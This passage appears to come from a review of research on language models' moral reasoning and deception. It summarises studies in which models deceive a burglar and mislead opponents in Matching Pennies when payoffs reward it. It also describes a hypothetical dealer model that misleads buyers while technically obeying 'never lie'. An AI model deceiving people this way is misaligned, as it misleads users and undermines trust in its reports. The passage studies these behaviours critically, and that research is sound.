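A model may make consistent and humane judgements and still not act on them. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar distinguishes the ability to recognise which actions the reasons support from the disposition to take those actions. Each can exist without the other, and people often do things they know are wrong. His research has mostly concerned the ability. Alignment depends more on the disposition, and he describes the research's value for alignment as a bet.

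There is good evidence that models recognise moral considerations. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, reexamined the MoReBench benchmark, in which philosophers wrote a checklist for each dilemma of the points a good analysis should cover. Free-form analyses by three leading models scored between 68% and 72% against the checklists. When Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write checklists themselves, the models' checklists covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' content.

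However, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, produced a checklist that covered 86%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 84%. Either small models know nearly as much about ethics as large ones, or almost any long list of considerations will score well. Either way, a high score is weak evidence of how a model weighs those considerations, and even weaker evidence of how it acts.

We could learn more about a model's behaviour from the story experiments in earlier sections if the model applied the same concepts when following instructions. Suppose a car dealer has a model answer buyers' questions and tells it never to lie. A buyer asks whether a van has ever been in a crash, and the model knows that it has. It replies, truthfully, that the owner has never made an insurance claim. Most people would call this kind of reply a lie. But if the model's concept of lying covers only false statements, it has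 followed the instruction as it understands it. The dealer could have discovered this beforehand from the model's judgements of stories about other sellers.

This is an argument, not an experimental finding. It assumes that a model uses the same concept of lying when it judges and when it acts. An instruction not to lie might work differently, for instance if the word "lie" made cautious and complete answers more likely. To check, a tester could give each model two sessions. In one, the model would judge whether a seller who gave the reply about insurance had lied. In the other, it would be the seller, with an instruction not to lie and a reward for closing the sale. If the argument is right, models that don't call the reply a lie will use such replies more often than models that do, and telling the models not to mislead buyers should remove most of the difference.

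### What models do when they could deceive

Early research on models' own deception tested whether they could deceive. Hagendorff (2023), in *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models*, wrote 1,920 short tasks for ten models, half about understanding false beliefs and half about inducing them. In one task, a burglar asks the model which room contains an expensive object, and the model's goal is to stop him from stealing it. In another, the model can put a misleading label on one of two boxes. In harder versions, the burglar expects a trick, so the model has to point him to the right place to deceive him. The table gives the percentage of deceptive answers from the two most capable models, which Hagendorff tested in July 2023.

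| Situation | ChatGPT: room | ChatGPT: label | GPT-4: room | GPT-4: label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A burglar | 90 | 98 | 98 | 100 |
| A burglar who expects a trick | 6 | 3 | 12 | 62 |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 3 | 4 | 70 | 73 |
| An ordinary visitor | 9 | 36 | 0.4 | 23 |
| An ordinary visitor, after a prompt encouraging unethical strategies | 53 | 49 | 60 | 91 |

The results for the burglar measure skill at deception. Most people would want him deceived, so a high figure doesn't suggest bad character, and Hagendorff makes no claim about how inclined models are to deceive in general. The results for the ordinary visitor come closer to measuring inclination, but a model that gives the wrong label may sometimes have confused which box holds what. Across the ten models, those that better understood simple false beliefs also tended to be better at simple deception (correlations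 of 0.61 and 0.67). Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, explains why this should both please and worry developers. A model that can infer what users believe can explain things to them at the right level, but it can also manipulate them.

Taylor and Bergen studied whether 18 models would deceive without being told to. In their main game, a version of Matching Pennies, the model and another player each choose A or B. The model scores if the choices match, and the other player scores if they differ. The model chooses first, then sends the other player a message. If the model chooses A but writes "I've decided to choose B", a player who believes the message will also choose A, and the model will score. Each model played 144 times under each set of conditions.

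Every model misrepresented its choice under at least some conditions. To find out whether this was strategic, Taylor and Bergen removed the advantage of deceiving, in one version by setting all payoffs to zero and in another by having the opponent choose before the message arrived. Each change made 11 of the 18 models misrepresent their choices significantly less often. A cooperative game, in which both players could get the highest score together, made less difference. In the paper's statistical tests, four models deceived less in the cooperative game than in Matching Pennies, although the paper's discussion mentions only one.

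Another version added the sentence "Remember that lying is morally wrong". This significantly reduced misrepresentation in eight models and eliminated it in GPT-4 Turbo, while Llama 3 70B still deceived at a fairly high rate. The reminder resembles the car dealer's instruction, but it can't test the argument about concepts of lying, because a false statement about one's own choice is a clear lie. Models should treat it the same way whether their concept of lying is narrow or broad.

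The study is also rare in comparing how models judge with how they act. Taylor and Bergen gave the models the causal task from *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, which includes many *MoCa* stories whose answers come from people's judgements. Models that scored higher on it increased their misrepresentation more when payoffs made it worthwhile (a correlation of 0.57). The opposite would be expected if agreeing with people about causes made models behave better. But the correlation comes from only 17 models, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The task also includes logical questions about causes, and more capable models may simply be better at both the task and the game.

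Misrepresentation in such a game is not clearly bad behaviour either. People bluff in poker without anyone questioning their honesty, and the rules of Matching Pennies don't require players to be truthful. The results are more worrying as evidence that models respond to incentives to deceive, because models might do the same in a negotiation.

In *Think Before You Lie* (2026), Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues measured how often models recommend deception to a user, which is closer to judgement. In one of their dilemmas, a manager praises someone for a teammate's analysis. The person can accept the praise, or correct the manager and lose a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The researchers tested six open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3 families, as well as Gemini 3 Flash. For the open models, they read the probability given to each option, either immediately or after up to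 64 sentences of reasoning.

Without reasoning, the models favoured the honest option about 80% of the time, though less often as honesty required a greater sacrifice. Reasoning made them more likely to recommend honesty, and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect. Yuan and colleagues contrast this with experiments in which people became less honest when they had time to deliberate, so here the models differ from people for the better.

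The models' reasoning does not seem to be what leads them to recommend honesty. When another model read Gemma's reasoning with the decision removed, it correctly predicted 97% of the honest recommendations but only 53% of the deceptive ones, which is no better than guessing. Rewording the dilemma, sampling again and adding random noise to the model's internal states all reversed deceptive recommendations more often than honest ones. Yuan and colleagues therefore suggest that honesty occupies a larger and more stable region of a model's internal states, so almost any shift in those states ends in an honest recommendation. Part of the asymmetry would appear even without this difference in stability. If a model recommends honesty in 80% of its samples for a dilemma, a new sample will reverse 80% of its deceptive answers and only 20% of its honest ones.

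This result seems to conflict with Taylor and Bergen's, because in their study models trained to reason misrepresented their choices more than similar models without that training. But Yuan and colleagues mostly compared the same model with and without reasoning, while Taylor and Bergen compared differently trained models. The tasks also differ, since a model loses nothing by advising an employee to give a colleague credit but loses at Matching Pennies if it tells the truth. A model could easily recommend honesty to others and bluff when it has points to win.

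### Principles and verdicts

People who recommend one thing and do another are hypocrites. Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, use the word for a related mismatch between the principles a model endorses and its verdicts on particular cases, neither of which measures behaviour. They gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 a questionnaire about the importance of values such as fairness and loyalty, and 68 short stories in which someone violates a value, for example by copying a classmate's exam answers. Each model answered both in the same session, 100 times with the questionnaire first and 100 times with the stories first.

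People who care more about a value usually judge violations of it more harshly. People's questionnaire answers explained between 17% and 38% of the variation in their verdicts, depending on the value. The models' answers explained about 10% at most, and usually much less. Claude's ratings of purity predicted its verdicts on every kind of violation, including unfairness and disloyalty. Nunes and colleagues conclude that both models behaved hypocritically.

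The method can't support so strong a conclusion, because it relies on differences between runs. Suppose a model rates loyalty as very important and condemns every act of disloyalty, in the same way each time. Its principles and verdicts agree perfectly, but neither varies, so one can't predict the other. This nearly happened with Claude, which gave the same answer to each of the 30 items in every run when the questionnaire came first. GPT-4's answers varied more, and its earlier answers were still in the session when it answered the second part, so the weak link is somewhat better evidence in its case. It would be better to test whether a model judges violations of its highest-ranked values most harshly, and to compare many models.

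Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, looked for a similar gap in 13 newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1. They gave the models six dilemmas and used Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles, to classify the reasons the models gave for their choices. The two highest stages accounted for 86% of the responses, compared with about 20% in people. In most models, the reasons broadly fitted the choices, but GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B gave high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers associate with lower stages.

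Language models did the classifying. Kohlberg's stages also describe reasons better than choices. In his best-known dilemma, a man can steal a drug to save his wife. He could refuse because he fears prison or because he respects everyone's rights, so the refusal alone doesn't reveal his stage. The models' uniformly high-minded reasons are better evidence that they have learned how mature moral reasoning sounds. Someone testing a model should therefore give its verdicts more weight than its explanations.

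### Which people to match

Matching an AI system to "people" requires choosing whose values it should match. Street notes that these could be the values of its designer, its user, its distributor or society at large, and that choosing between them is a normative problem that no technical method settles. Fine-tuning on the preferences of thousands of people tends to smooth out their differences.

The choice of group matters more for some questions than for others. In the German survey, the predicted side-effect effect was far smaller for religious immigrant fathers of young children than for native women in management without a religion. Yet the majority in both groups would call the harm intentional and the help unintentional. A model's single verdict can therefore match both majorities, but predicting how many people would say "yes" requires specifying the group. For lying, even the majority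 verdict might differ between groups. Indonesian speakers gave more weight than English speakers to whether a statement was false, so the two groups could disagree about whether someone who tells the truth by accident has lied.

On many questions no group has a settled view. People were almost evenly divided on over a third of the *MoCa* stories, so a model that gives a firm answer to one of these contradicts nearly half of the people asked, whichever answer it gives. Lazar doesn't treat moral competence as matching a set of correct answers, because people in liberal democracies disagree deeply about moral questions. An adviser can respect that disagreement by saying that people are divided and explaining why. A model that has to approve or reject a claim can't do this, so whoever is accountable for the decision should choose the standard and publish it.

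Matching a model's answers to each user's own community works badly when users are in dispute, even though it may seem fairest. Street warns that giving people different answers to the same question can create inequalities of information and lead to discrimination. Suppose an employee and her manager each ask a model whether she intentionally caused an accident at work. If the model fits its answer to whoever is asking, it could tell the manager that the employee did and tell the employee that she didn't. Both would then go into the disciplinary hearing believing that an impartial adviser agreed with them.
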